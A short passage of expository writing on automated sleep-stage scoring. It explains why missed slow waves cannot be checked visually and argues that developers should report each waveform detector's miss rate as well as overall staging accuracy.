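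The manual's order of precedence determines whether a technologist can confirm a stage directly or must first rule out others. N3 comes first, so finding enough slow waves confirms it. Spindles support N2 only if the epoch doesn't qualify for N3, Wake or REM, and a technologist can confirm N1 only by ruling out every other stage.

For N3, then, a good display can largely replace trust in the software. For N2, the tool would also have to show what it did not find, such as "slow waves: 2 seconds, 6 needed". A technologist can't check that figure by looking at the marked waves, because the error would be in the waves the software failed to mark. The technologist must either search the whole epoch or rely on the detector, and relying on it is reasonable only if someone has measured how often it misses slow waves in similar patients. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument for validation therefore still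 applies to waves the software did not find. Developers would need to report how often each waveform detector misses its target, as well as how often the final stage is right.
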